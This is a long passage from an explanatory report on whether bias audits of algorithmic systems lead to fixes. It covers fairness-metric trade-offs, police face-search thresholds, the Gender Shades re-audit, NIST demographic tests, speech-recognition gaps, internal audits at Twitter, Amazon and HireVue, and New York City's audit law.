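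FPR for group A = 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 43%

FPR for group B = 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 19%

Suppose a tool flags 65% of the people who reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and 60% of its flags are correct in each group. In group B, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 195 of them, so it flags 325 people in total. The other 130 are among the 700 people who don't reoffend, which is 19% of them. In group A, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 325 of them, so it flags about 542 people in total. The other 217 are among the 500 who don't reoffend, which is 43% of them.

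When base rates differ, a developer cannot meet an auditor's demand that a useful tool be equal on all three measures, unless every flag is correct. If the developer equalises the false positive rates, either a flag will indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group, or the tool will miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

This is a weaker reason to leave a tool alone than it may seem, because a more accurate tool would still harm fewer people. If the PPV rose to 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 16% and 7%, and the gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 9. Their ratio would stay at 2.3, because it depends only on the base rates. An auditor who reported only ratios would therefore see no improvement, although far fewer people in both groups would be wrongly flagged.

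The base rates may also be wrong. Records normally show who was arrested again, and not everyone who reoffends gets arrested. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests will then reproduce that difference, much as Optum's model reproduced unequal spending on health care.

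The formula doesn't determine which error matters more. A defendant who stays in jail because of a false flag has good reason to care about the false positive rate, but judges who use the scores may reasonably want a seven to mean the same for everyone. The choice between these measures depends on what the score is for and how much harm each error does. Until someone with authority chooses, a developer can keep citing the measure its tool passes.

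Even a definition set in advance can leave room for argument. The National Physical Laboratory treats a face-search system as equitable if performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation isn't statistically significant, or if it is "inconsequential for the data subject in the operational setting". The Home Office's defence depends on human checks making the variation harmless, which the laboratory didn't test. Even if the laboratory measured a large gap, the Home Office could still maintain that it doesn't affect who comes under investigation.

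### Divided responsibility and missing data

An organisation that accepts a finding may still be unable to fix the problem alone. In the database case, Cognitec made the algorithm, the Home Office bought it, the police chiefs' council ordered the threshold change, and individual forces ran the searches. The council could change the threshold within weeks, but correcting the model was up to Cognitec and replacing it was up to the Home Office. Inspectors were still finding the bias more than two years after police chiefs learned of it.

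The figures from Xiao and colleagues fit this pattern. Companies that make or sell AI were responsible for the design change in 109 of the 112 incidents that led to one. Many of those companies also ran the product themselves, but a deployer that buys its software will usually have to persuade the vendor to change it. More than one kind of organisation or group carried out the same type of response in only 29% of incidents, and most of those shared responses were investigations, lawsuits or public statements. Some vendors won't explain how their product works, as Barcelona's employment agency found when it couldn't learn how its search platform matched candidates to jobs.

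An organisation may also lack the data to confirm a bias or check a fix. At pymetrics, most applicants didn't state their race. The problem is harder for police, who don't know the identity or ethnicity of a person in a CCTV still until they have solved the case. The laboratory instead used volunteers who had stated their ethnicity, so its results apply better to clear photographs than to the blurred ones that police often have.

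According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that police don't always log their searches. Without records of each search and what followed, nobody can count how many people came under suspicion because of a false match, or compare the numbers by race. The public learns about individual cases mainly from reporters, and these cases show that the checks can fail but not how often. Wilding and Booth mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after face-search software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

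### Legal risk and the lack of a duty to act

Finding a bias can expose an organisation to more legal risk than never looking for one. An employer that audits its hiring tool and finds adverse impact may create evidence for anyone who later sues, especially if it keeps using the tool. Legal action followed about one in six of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues classified, although few of those cases had been resolved by the end of the study. It is hard to say how much this risk deters audits, because a company that decides against one on its lawyers' advice has no reason to announce it.

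Correcting a bias also carries legal risk if the correction depends on race, as with separate cut-off scores in US hiring. British police might have kept more of their leads by raising the threshold only for the groups with high false positive rates. But operators would have had to guess the race of the person in each picture and choose the threshold based on that guess, which would have invited a legal challenge. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids that problem but loses more leads. A legal limit on one kind of correction can therefore leave an organisation with only the options it is least willing to accept.

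In many cases, no law clearly requires the organisation to fix what an audit finds. New York City's hiring law requires disclosure but not a fix. UK public bodies must by law have "due regard" to equality, which means taking it seriously but doesn't prescribe a particular fix. The police chiefs' council responded to the laboratory's findings by updating its equality assessments. The inspectors said in November that no comprehensive law governs the use of facial recognition, and Bot Mutiny quotes their view that legislation "hasn't kept up" with the technology. The ICO has audited several forces, but in August 2026 it was still calling on police to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

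The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on November 4, says the government intends to legislate and to set up an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government hasn't yet said whether that body could stop police from lowering a threshold to get more matches.

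## Does publicly naming a biased product get it fixed?

British police chiefs knew about the bias in their face-search software for more than a year before the public did. Auditors can avoid such a delay by publishing their results and naming the companies, hoping that embarrassment or competition will lead the companies to fix the bias. The best evidence on whether this works comes from Gender Shades and a re-audit of the same companies' products 15 months after the first tests.

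### Gender Shades and its re-audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. In two existing benchmarks, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well while often failing on darker faces. The researchers built a new benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose because many members were women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split in half into lighter and darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, about 270 people.

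In May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. They reported that the products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The auditors warned the companies before making the results public, much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. On December 19, 2017, they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The *New York Times* named the companies when it reported the results on February 9, 2018, and the conference presentation followed on February 24. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

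*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and a small face-recognition firm called Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
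|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points at IBM, about 19 at Microsoft and 30.4 at Face++. The rate for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points because it was already close to zero. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company. Amazon's product misclassified about 85 of the darker-skinned women tested, and Microsoft's misclassified about four.

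IBM tested its new version on a replica of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, far below the 16.97% found in the re-audit. IBM had counted only the predictions its software made with at least 99% confidence, which leaves out many of the harder faces.

The companies mostly credited better training data. Microsoft wrote that it had changed its training data and its testing, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM. Outsiders can't check how much the data contributed, and in experiments by Albiero and colleagues, balanced data alone did not close the gap between men and women. As part of its effort, IBM built a new dataset, Diversity in Faces, from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be included.

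### Did the publicity cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini think that being named in the Gender Shades audit led companies to fix their products. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they released their new versions. In August 2018, the two companies that the audit hadn't named had accuracy gaps about as large as those of the named companies a year earlier, which suggests that the industry as a whole had not improved. One of the two, Kairos, had responded publicly to Gender Shades and seemed to take the problem seriously. Its product still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women, so knowing about the problem was apparently not enough to get it fixed.

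But this is a weak experiment. It covered only five companies, and the ones named weren't chosen at random. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts that the study proves the companies could reduce the bias, but not that the audit caused them to respond.

General progress in the field could also produce much of the pattern. Since lighter-skinned men had almost no errors left, any better model would make its largest gains elsewhere. IBM's figures allow a rough check. Multiplying darker-skinned women's share of the benchmark by their error rate gives their contribution to IBM's overall error:

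2017: 0.213 × 34.7 = 7.4 of 12.1 points

2018: 0.213 × 17.0 = 3.6 of 4.4 points

IBM roughly halved its error rate for darker-skinned women. The remaining errors imply that the rate for everyone else fell by more than 80%, from about 6% to about 1%. IBM therefore seems more likely to have improved the model overall than to have targeted the group with the worst results.

The companies might also have tuned their products to the benchmark. The researchers hadn't given it to any company by the time of the re-audit, but the published paper contained enough detail to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM built a replica. Official portraits are also easy for the software to analyze, since the lighting is steady and the face is turned to the camera, and the auditors left out any face that the software failed to find. Testing the new versions on a different balanced set of faces would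 show whether the improvement carried over.

The audit probably led IBM and Microsoft to update their products sooner. All three companies released new versions within about half a year of the warning, and two of them cited the audit as a reason. The evidence that the audit influenced Face++ is weaker, because the company improved the most but hardly responded in public, at least in English. Publicity may not have prompted IBM's update either, since IBM had updated results ready when Buolamwini presented the paper. For IBM, a private warning with a publication date may have been enough.

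### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the re-audit. FedScoop's *Study finds biases in Amazon Rekognition’s facial analysis tool* quotes Matt Wood, who managed AI at the company's cloud division. Wood objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender, and that such a test can't show how accurately a product recognises faces. He said they had also used an outdated version. In an internal test of face recognition on parliamentary photographs and a set of a million images, he said, there were no false matches at the recommended 99% confidence threshold. Amazon called the paper misleading and said its results did not match the company's own extensive testing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*.

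Wood was right that guessing gender and matching identities are different tasks. But the re-audit's finding was about guessing gender, which Amazon also sold as a feature, so a test of face matching doesn't refute it. Reporting only false matches at a strict threshold also leaves out how many true matches the software missed.

Customers don't always use the strict threshold, either. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested the same product's face matching and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, disproportionately people of colour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts the argument that followed. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, although the documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement, and that the mix of people in the mugshots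 might explain the racial difference. The ACLU answered that a product with inaccurate default settings and little guidance was dangerous. Both sides had a point, but a police force that kept the default would have got the ACLU's results.

Months before the re-audit came out, Buolamwini wrote in a letter to Amazon that even flawless products could be used to abuse marginalised communities. In April 2019, at least 25 prominent AI researchers, some of them at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, asked Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition technology to police, according to *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology* (Metz and Singer, 2019).

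Amazon did pause police use for at least a year, but only in June 2020, amid widespread protests for racial equity. Microsoft said at the same time that it would not sell face recognition to police until a federal law regulated it. IBM left the market altogether, and was the only one of the three to remove a biased product rather than limit who could buy it. The audit had helped to make the issue prominent, but these decisions came two years later, during the national protests.

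### Face recognition since the audit

Face recognition still showed bias after the improvement in guessing gender. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a test of 189 face-recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false positives (matches between different people) were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

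NIST has kept testing products that their makers choose to submit, and it publishes the results for each product by name. Its ranking is an ongoing version of Gender Shades, with the advantage that the test photographs are secret, so makers can't easily tune their products to them.

A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False negative rates differ fairly little between groups, according to the Federation of American Scientists. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces the differences largely to photography, such as poor lighting on dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall person. An airport may therefore be able to reduce them without a new algorithm.

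The differences in false positives are much larger and occur even with excellent photographs. In results from March 2025, the ten most accurate algorithms produced false positives about 23 times as often, on average, for people born in West Africa as for those born in Eastern Europe. The rate was about 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

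These ratios have weaknesses. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and if one country's records contain more photographs filed under the wrong name, its people will seem to have more false matches. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups. His figure is one company's unpublished estimate, whereas NIST's tests use over a billion pairs of photographs.

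The underlying rates look tiny. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about one comparison in 33,000 gives a false match overall. But a police search compares one face with a whole database, and the chances add up. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. Then the approximate chance that a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a false match is:

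Women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2

Men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

About one search in five for such a woman would return a false match, compared with one in 125 for a man, even though the database contains fewer women.

Face recognition products differ widely in how much their error rates vary between demographic groups. In NIST's search tests, one algorithm gave false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains a small part of the 200-fold difference. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a NIST scientist who works on these tests, reported that false match rates still depend on demographics for most of the algorithms that companies submit.

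Years of public ranking have had mixed effects. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies with leading products, each of which had submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced the ratios between groups' error rates by region of birth, sex and age. Rank One's Klare said that NIST's tests had helped the company find racial differences and reduce them. SenseTime's ratios grew, and the other companies had mixed results. Absolute differences have generally shrunk as the algorithms have become more accurate, but some companies' relative gaps have widened under the same public scrutiny.

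### Speech recognition

Software that turns speech into text offers a comparison with a less encouraging history. Auditors measure it by the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaces with other words, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words the person said. If someone says 20 words and the software replaces three, leaves out one and adds one, the rate is 25%.

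In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues audited five major commercial speech recognition systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every vendor's system made more errors for Black speakers, according to the summary in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn and Kersken, 2024). The auditors mainly blamed the part of the software that interprets sounds, because its training data included too little speech by Black Americans.

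A study that looks like a recent re-test turns out to be older. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, published their results in October 2025 but tested the products in 2022:

| System | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 24% | 14% |
| Google | 26% | 16% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% |
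| Amazon | 9% | 7% |
| Average | 20% | 15% |

The average gap is 5 points, compared with 16 in 2020, but this isn't good evidence that the gap narrowed. The test had only four speakers in each group, and they read single words inside a fixed phrase. The researchers point out that dialect features are more frequent in conversation, so a test of ordinary speech might well have found more errors. IBM had equal error rates for Black and white speakers, but comparing only those two groups would miss its 35% error rate for Mexican American speakers.

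More recent work suggests that the gap has persisted. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the field, finds consistently higher error rates for speakers of the dialect, although the studies it cites for this date from 2020 to 2022. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) found the same weakness in a newer kind of speech model, which learns largely from recordings without transcripts. *Connecting the Dots* (October 2026) still described "enduring performance gaps" between standard and minority varieties of English. Without a repeat of the 2020 audit on the same recordings, it is hard to say how far the companies it tested have narrowed their own gaps.

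Speech recognisers' higher error rate on African American English is at least partly fixable. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers used software to pick out recordings in the dialect and trained a speech recogniser further on them. The recogniser's error rate on the dialect fell by 7.7%, and the relative gap with mainstream English fell by 38.9%, though most of the gap remained.

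### When naming seems to work

There are too few cases to be sure why naming worked better for some products than for others, but the differences between them suggest possible reasons.

Gender Shades was easy to repeat. Anyone with a developer's account could send the same portraits to the latest version of a product and count the mistakes, so a company that announced a fix risked an embarrassing re-test, as happened to IBM. Speech systems are harder to re-test because auditors need accurate transcripts, and Scott and colleagues cite research showing that differences in audio quality can distort comparisons between groups. Outsiders also had no simple way to re-test Optum's care-management software.

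The audit also named competitors together, and Raji and Buolamwini argue that once one company reacted, the others had to follow or look worse to the same customers. All three companies could act on the finding themselves because they controlled their own models. Publicity can also lead to fixes less directly, by prompting a company's staff to investigate, as with Twitter's image cropping, or by leading to a lawsuit, as with ProPublica's reports on Facebook ads.

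The fix itself probably mattered most, because it made the products better for everyone. Darker-skinned women account for about half of IBM's overall improvement on the benchmark, and none of the three companies had to accept worse results for any group. A customer with few photographs of darker-skinned women would have gained less but lost nothing. British police, by contrast, faced a trade-off, because a fairer threshold gave them fewer leads.

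NIST repeats its tests and names the rivals, which meets the first two of these conditions, but an algorithm with a smaller gap between groups doesn't always rank higher. The most accurate algorithm in the March 2025 results gave false positives about 17 times as often for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, and a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would still have put it first.

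## What happens to audit findings inside companies?

A company can find a bias in its own product before any outsider does. Its internal auditors tend to have better access than outside auditors. In the 2022 survey behind *Who Audits the Auditors?*, no internal auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, while 58% of commissioned auditors and half of independent ones did. But internal auditors have much less control over whether the bias gets fixed, because they have to persuade the colleagues responsible for the model, who often have a launch date to meet, to change it.

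### How an internal audit is meant to work

The best-known plan for an internal audit comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. It borrows from aviation and medical devices, where manufacturers must document how they design a product. The plan is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The audit takes place before launch, while changes are still fairly easy to make.

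| Stage | What the auditors do | What the product team supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and whom it might harm | Product requirements and a statement of ethical aims |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start a list of possible failures | Interviews and existing design records |
| Artifact collection | Check that the documentation is complete | Descriptions of the model's performance and its training data |
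| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity | The system itself |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and write a report | A plan for fixing the problems, written jointly with the auditors |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented company that builds a smile detector for photo booths. Its auditors find that the detector works less well for some groups. The engineers could retrain it on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the automatic trigger. The company also has a client who wants software to screen families for child abuse, where a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. An audit of that project might lead the company to cancel it.

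The auditors present their findings to the product team and the company's leaders, who decide whether to launch. The framework doesn't give the auditors a veto or specify how close two groups' error rates must be for a model to pass. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but until it does, a company can choose a pass mark after seeing its results. The five stages end with a repair plan, so a company could complete them all without checking that the repair worked.

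A design history file should let a later reader reconstruct who decided what and why, which would help when a model changes hands or a regulator asks questions. But *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that people in the industry often regard such documentation as optional and too slow for the pace of their work.

### Where findings stall

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products and finds progress. In studies from before 2023, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public scandal. More recent studies describe established in-house tests and specialised staff. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

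Product teams usually set the timetable and budget, so the people testing for bias may have time only for a superficial check. Managers often resist proposed fixes that would cost money or delay a launch. In the 2022 survey, 23 of 43 auditors said they lacked the power to require specific changes before a system went into use.

Deng and colleagues counted papers, not companies or audits, so these figures show how common the complaint is but not how many findings lead to no fix. Most of the papers rely on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and people who agree to talk about fairness work may be unusually frustrated with it. Only two papers report controlled experiments.

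*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) draws on interviews with engineers at large technology companies who build recommender systems, which choose what users see. All of them spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. They struggled to communicate with their companies' fairness teams but had clear and productive contact with the lawyers. Managers didn't treat fairness problems as emergencies, so they gave them little weight when judging a project. A finding probably moves through such a company faster if it carries legal risk, and Deng and colleagues report that staff often invoke regulation to win support for their work.

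Working closely with the lawyers has a drawback, though. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an internal audit lead at a social media company said the risk and compliance department was the safest place for an audit team but also the worst, because engineers dread hearing from that department. The audit lead also described companies that declined to examine their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

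Many teams never produce an audit finding of bias. Of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 said they had no fairness techniques in place. Eleven reported using ordinary performance measures as a stand-in for fairness, which can hide a high error rate in a small group. Only three used explicit fairness metrics. In the survey for *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), 87% of respondents agreed that diverse datasets make AI fairer, but only 41% said their organisation audited its datasets for bias.

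The person who decides what to do about a finding may also not understand it. Deng and colleagues describe engineers who couldn't explain the results of a fairness test to managers, and managers who couldn't turn a policy into instructions for engineers. In one of the studies they reviewed, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair, which is possible with almost any model.

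In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) heard similar accounts from nine practitioners, who described weak enforcement of ethical standards and good intentions that faded under deadlines. Nine is too few to show how common these problems are, but the accounts agree with the larger body of interviews.

### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using software to crop photographs for timeline previews. A model trained on records of where people look first gave each part of a picture a "saliency" score, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. If a photograph showed two people standing far apart, the preview might show only one of them.

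Twitter had tested the model for bias before launch. Staff put two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face contained the highest score, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias, according to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), and the company didn't publish the test. But 200 trials are too few to rule out a modest bias. A model with no preference would choose each group about half the time, and chance alone could move that result by almost seven percentage points in either direction:

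1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

By this standard, a model that chose white faces 54% of the time would pass the test about four times in five.

In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, tweeted that Twitter's image crop favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Thousands of people saw the thread that weekend, and many ran their own tests. Twitter's machine learning ethics team, META, then investigated for four months, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

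The new test was much larger. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, using photographs of celebrities, which cut the margin of error to one percentage point. The company published these results in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021):

| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group |
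|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The widest gap was between white women and Black men, with the model choosing the white woman 63.5% of the time. The overall impact ratios were 0.85 for race and 0.72 for gender. Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring standard that flags ratios below 0.8, the racial gap that caused the outcry would have passed, but the gender gap would not.

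The software caused part of the problem by using only the highest score. Even if two faces scored almost the same, it would crop to the higher-scoring one every time someone shared the picture. The racial preference also depended on the rest of the image. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that high contrast raised the model's scores and that lighter skin stood out against the mostly dark backgrounds, but they called this explanation speculative.

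The researchers considered repairs, such as letting users choose among several possible crops, but recommended dropping the saliency-based crop because even a model that chose every group equally often would still decide for people how they appeared. Twitter agreed, and in March 2021 it began testing uncropped previews of standard-sized photographs on phones. It then released them to everyone, though in September it was still working on the change for its website.

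Twitter announced on October 1, 2020, that it was prioritizing relying less on automatic cropping, even though its own tests had so far shown no bias. The complaints therefore seem to have started the change, and the internal audit later confirmed the problem and gave the company a stronger argument for removing the crop.

Twitter then invited outsiders to look for more bias in its cropping code. Its bias bounty ran from July 30 to August 6, 2021, and offered five prizes of $500 to $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the model preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Others found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic in memes. Twitter had already removed much of the crop, so these findings could not have influenced that decision.

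Tech Brew's account also shows how much such a project needs a senior sponsor. Rumman Chowdhury, who led META, first got approval from the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal. The team still had to satisfy the legal, security and marketing departments, and one member recalled that mentioning Agrawal's support helped them get approval. The code was already public, which also helped because there were few trade secrets to protect.

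The scoring gave entries more points if the bias affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged work on bias against small groups such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harm.

Chowdhury hoped to make the bounty permanent. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed her entire team, as VentureBeat reported. Fortune (2023) described ethics teams as among the first teams technology companies cut to save money, although Google disputed reports about its own team and said responsible AI remained a top priority. A fix such as removing a crop can remain in place after the team that recommended it is gone, but a model that needs regular re-audits is more vulnerable to staff cuts because someone has to do them.

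### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon found bias in its own recruiting tool without any public complaint. From 2014 a team built an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool wasn't rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), which relays a Reuters investigation based on unnamed sources.

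The team first tried to fix the tool by editing it to treat terms related to women as neutral. But other details of a CV can reveal a person's sex, and Amazon couldn't be sure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon had given up the project by early 2017 (Privacy International, *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*).

*Who Audits the Auditors?* cites Amazon's recruiting tool as a case in which a company dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found discrimination. The bias may not have been the only reason. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which carries the Reuters report, also says the tool was returning results "almost at random". Amazon gave up very little by abandoning a tool that couldn't pick good candidates, so the case is weak evidence that a company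 would do the same with a biased product that was making money.

The public learned of this only in October 2018, more than a year after the project ended. Other employers building similar tools in the meantime could not learn from the failed repair.

### HireVue and the limits of a commissioned audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates from recorded video interviews. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. EPIC's *In re HireVue* alleges, among other things, that the company falsely denied using facial recognition and that it judged candidates' appearance with a secret algorithm. EPIC also argued that the tools were unproven and prone to bias.

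On January 12, 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. EPIC (2021) presented this as a response to its complaint and noted that the company acknowledged the public outcry. But according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, HireVue said it had stopped using the feature in March 2020, mainly because internal research found that its analysis of candidates' language had improved and the visual analysis no longer added much.

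Both explanations could be true. March 2020 was four months after the complaint, and a feature that draws public criticism is easier to drop once it has stopped being useful. But the timing alone can't show how much the complaint mattered. None of these accounts gives selection rates with and without facial analysis, so they can't show whether the change made the assessments fairer.

The commissioned audit probably didn't lead to the removal, because a favourable verdict gives a company no reason to remove anything. HireVue (2021) released the audit's results on the same day, quoting ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit covered much less than that quotation suggests. ORCAA examined one assessment, for early-career candidates, which HireVue described as a representative use. It relied on the company's documents and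 on interviews with people inside and outside the company. An employer using a different HireVue assessment, for a different job, could learn little from the result.

Auditors have little power to refuse such a narrow scope. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked organisations' unwillingness to be audited and the cost as their two biggest obstacles. An auditor who insists on a wider scope may lose the job to one who doesn't. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told the researchers that audits won't happen without pressure from regulators, lawsuits or the threat of a damaged reputation.

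Confidentiality keeps others from checking auditors' work. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Several of the rest said their client agreements prevented it. Most respondents thought auditors should publish at least some of this material.

In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation didn't make. This figure includes anyone who had even one recommendation go unheeded, so it isn't the share of recommendations that organisations ignored. Better evidence of the auditors' weak position is that 28 of 43 said organisations wouldn't commit to fixing problems within a set time. The sample is small, comes mostly from the United States and Europe, and combines internal, commissioned and independent auditors. The survey also predates New York's audit requirement, which took effect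 in 2023.

### Reporting flaws from outside

Software companies have long accepted reports of security holes from outsiders. Accepting reports of bias in the same way would give a company findings that its own staff missed, as Twitter's bounty did, without waiting for a scandal. These reports could matter most for generative AI, which produces text or images. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said they struggled to define a fair output because so many outputs are possible and it is unclear which groups they affect. A company that builds its product on another developer's model also can't see much of how that developer chose its data.

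Deng and colleagues found recent studies in which company staff recorded users' complaints in internal databases and used them in later tests. But such complaints don't always reach the auditors. In the 2022 survey, 18 of 43 auditors lacked the access they needed to reports of harm after launch, and 35% of those who answered another question either didn't know about such reporting or didn't use it in their audits. One internal audit lead said their company had a reporting system that few people used.

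A public database would let other companies learn about a flaw in a model they use. According to OECD OPSI, Bias Buccaneers, a group that organises bias bounties, planned to work with AVID, an open collection of known flaws in models and datasets. The group's first bounty involved Microsoft, Twitter and Oracle, among others. But an entry in a database doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw. *Who Audits the Auditors?* therefore recommends standard ways to collect reports of harm and respond to them. Its survey respondents ranked systematic reporting third among 13 priorities for regulation.

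A duty to respond would be harder to define for bias than for security. Kyra Yee, who worked on both Twitter's audit and its bounty, pointed out that a security hole either lets someone in or doesn't, while people disagree about what counts as harmful or fair. A company could answer every report as the developer of COMPAS did, by citing a measure its tool passes. To prevent that, the duty would have to require the company to state which measure it uses, what result it got for the group in the report, and by what date it will fix the problem or explain why it won't.

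## Do laws that require bias audits lead to fixes?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial systems. Its Local Law 144 applies to hiring software. Employers and vendors have since published more than a hundred audits, but the researchers who studied them could not tell whether any hiring tool had become fairer.

### What employers must do, and what they needn't

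The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" on job applicants or staff seeking promotion in the city. The yearly audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

The employer must also tell applicants that it will use the tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and what kind of data it collects. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded to the law, explains that an employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative. Some summaries of the law nonetheless describe the option to ask as a right to opt out.

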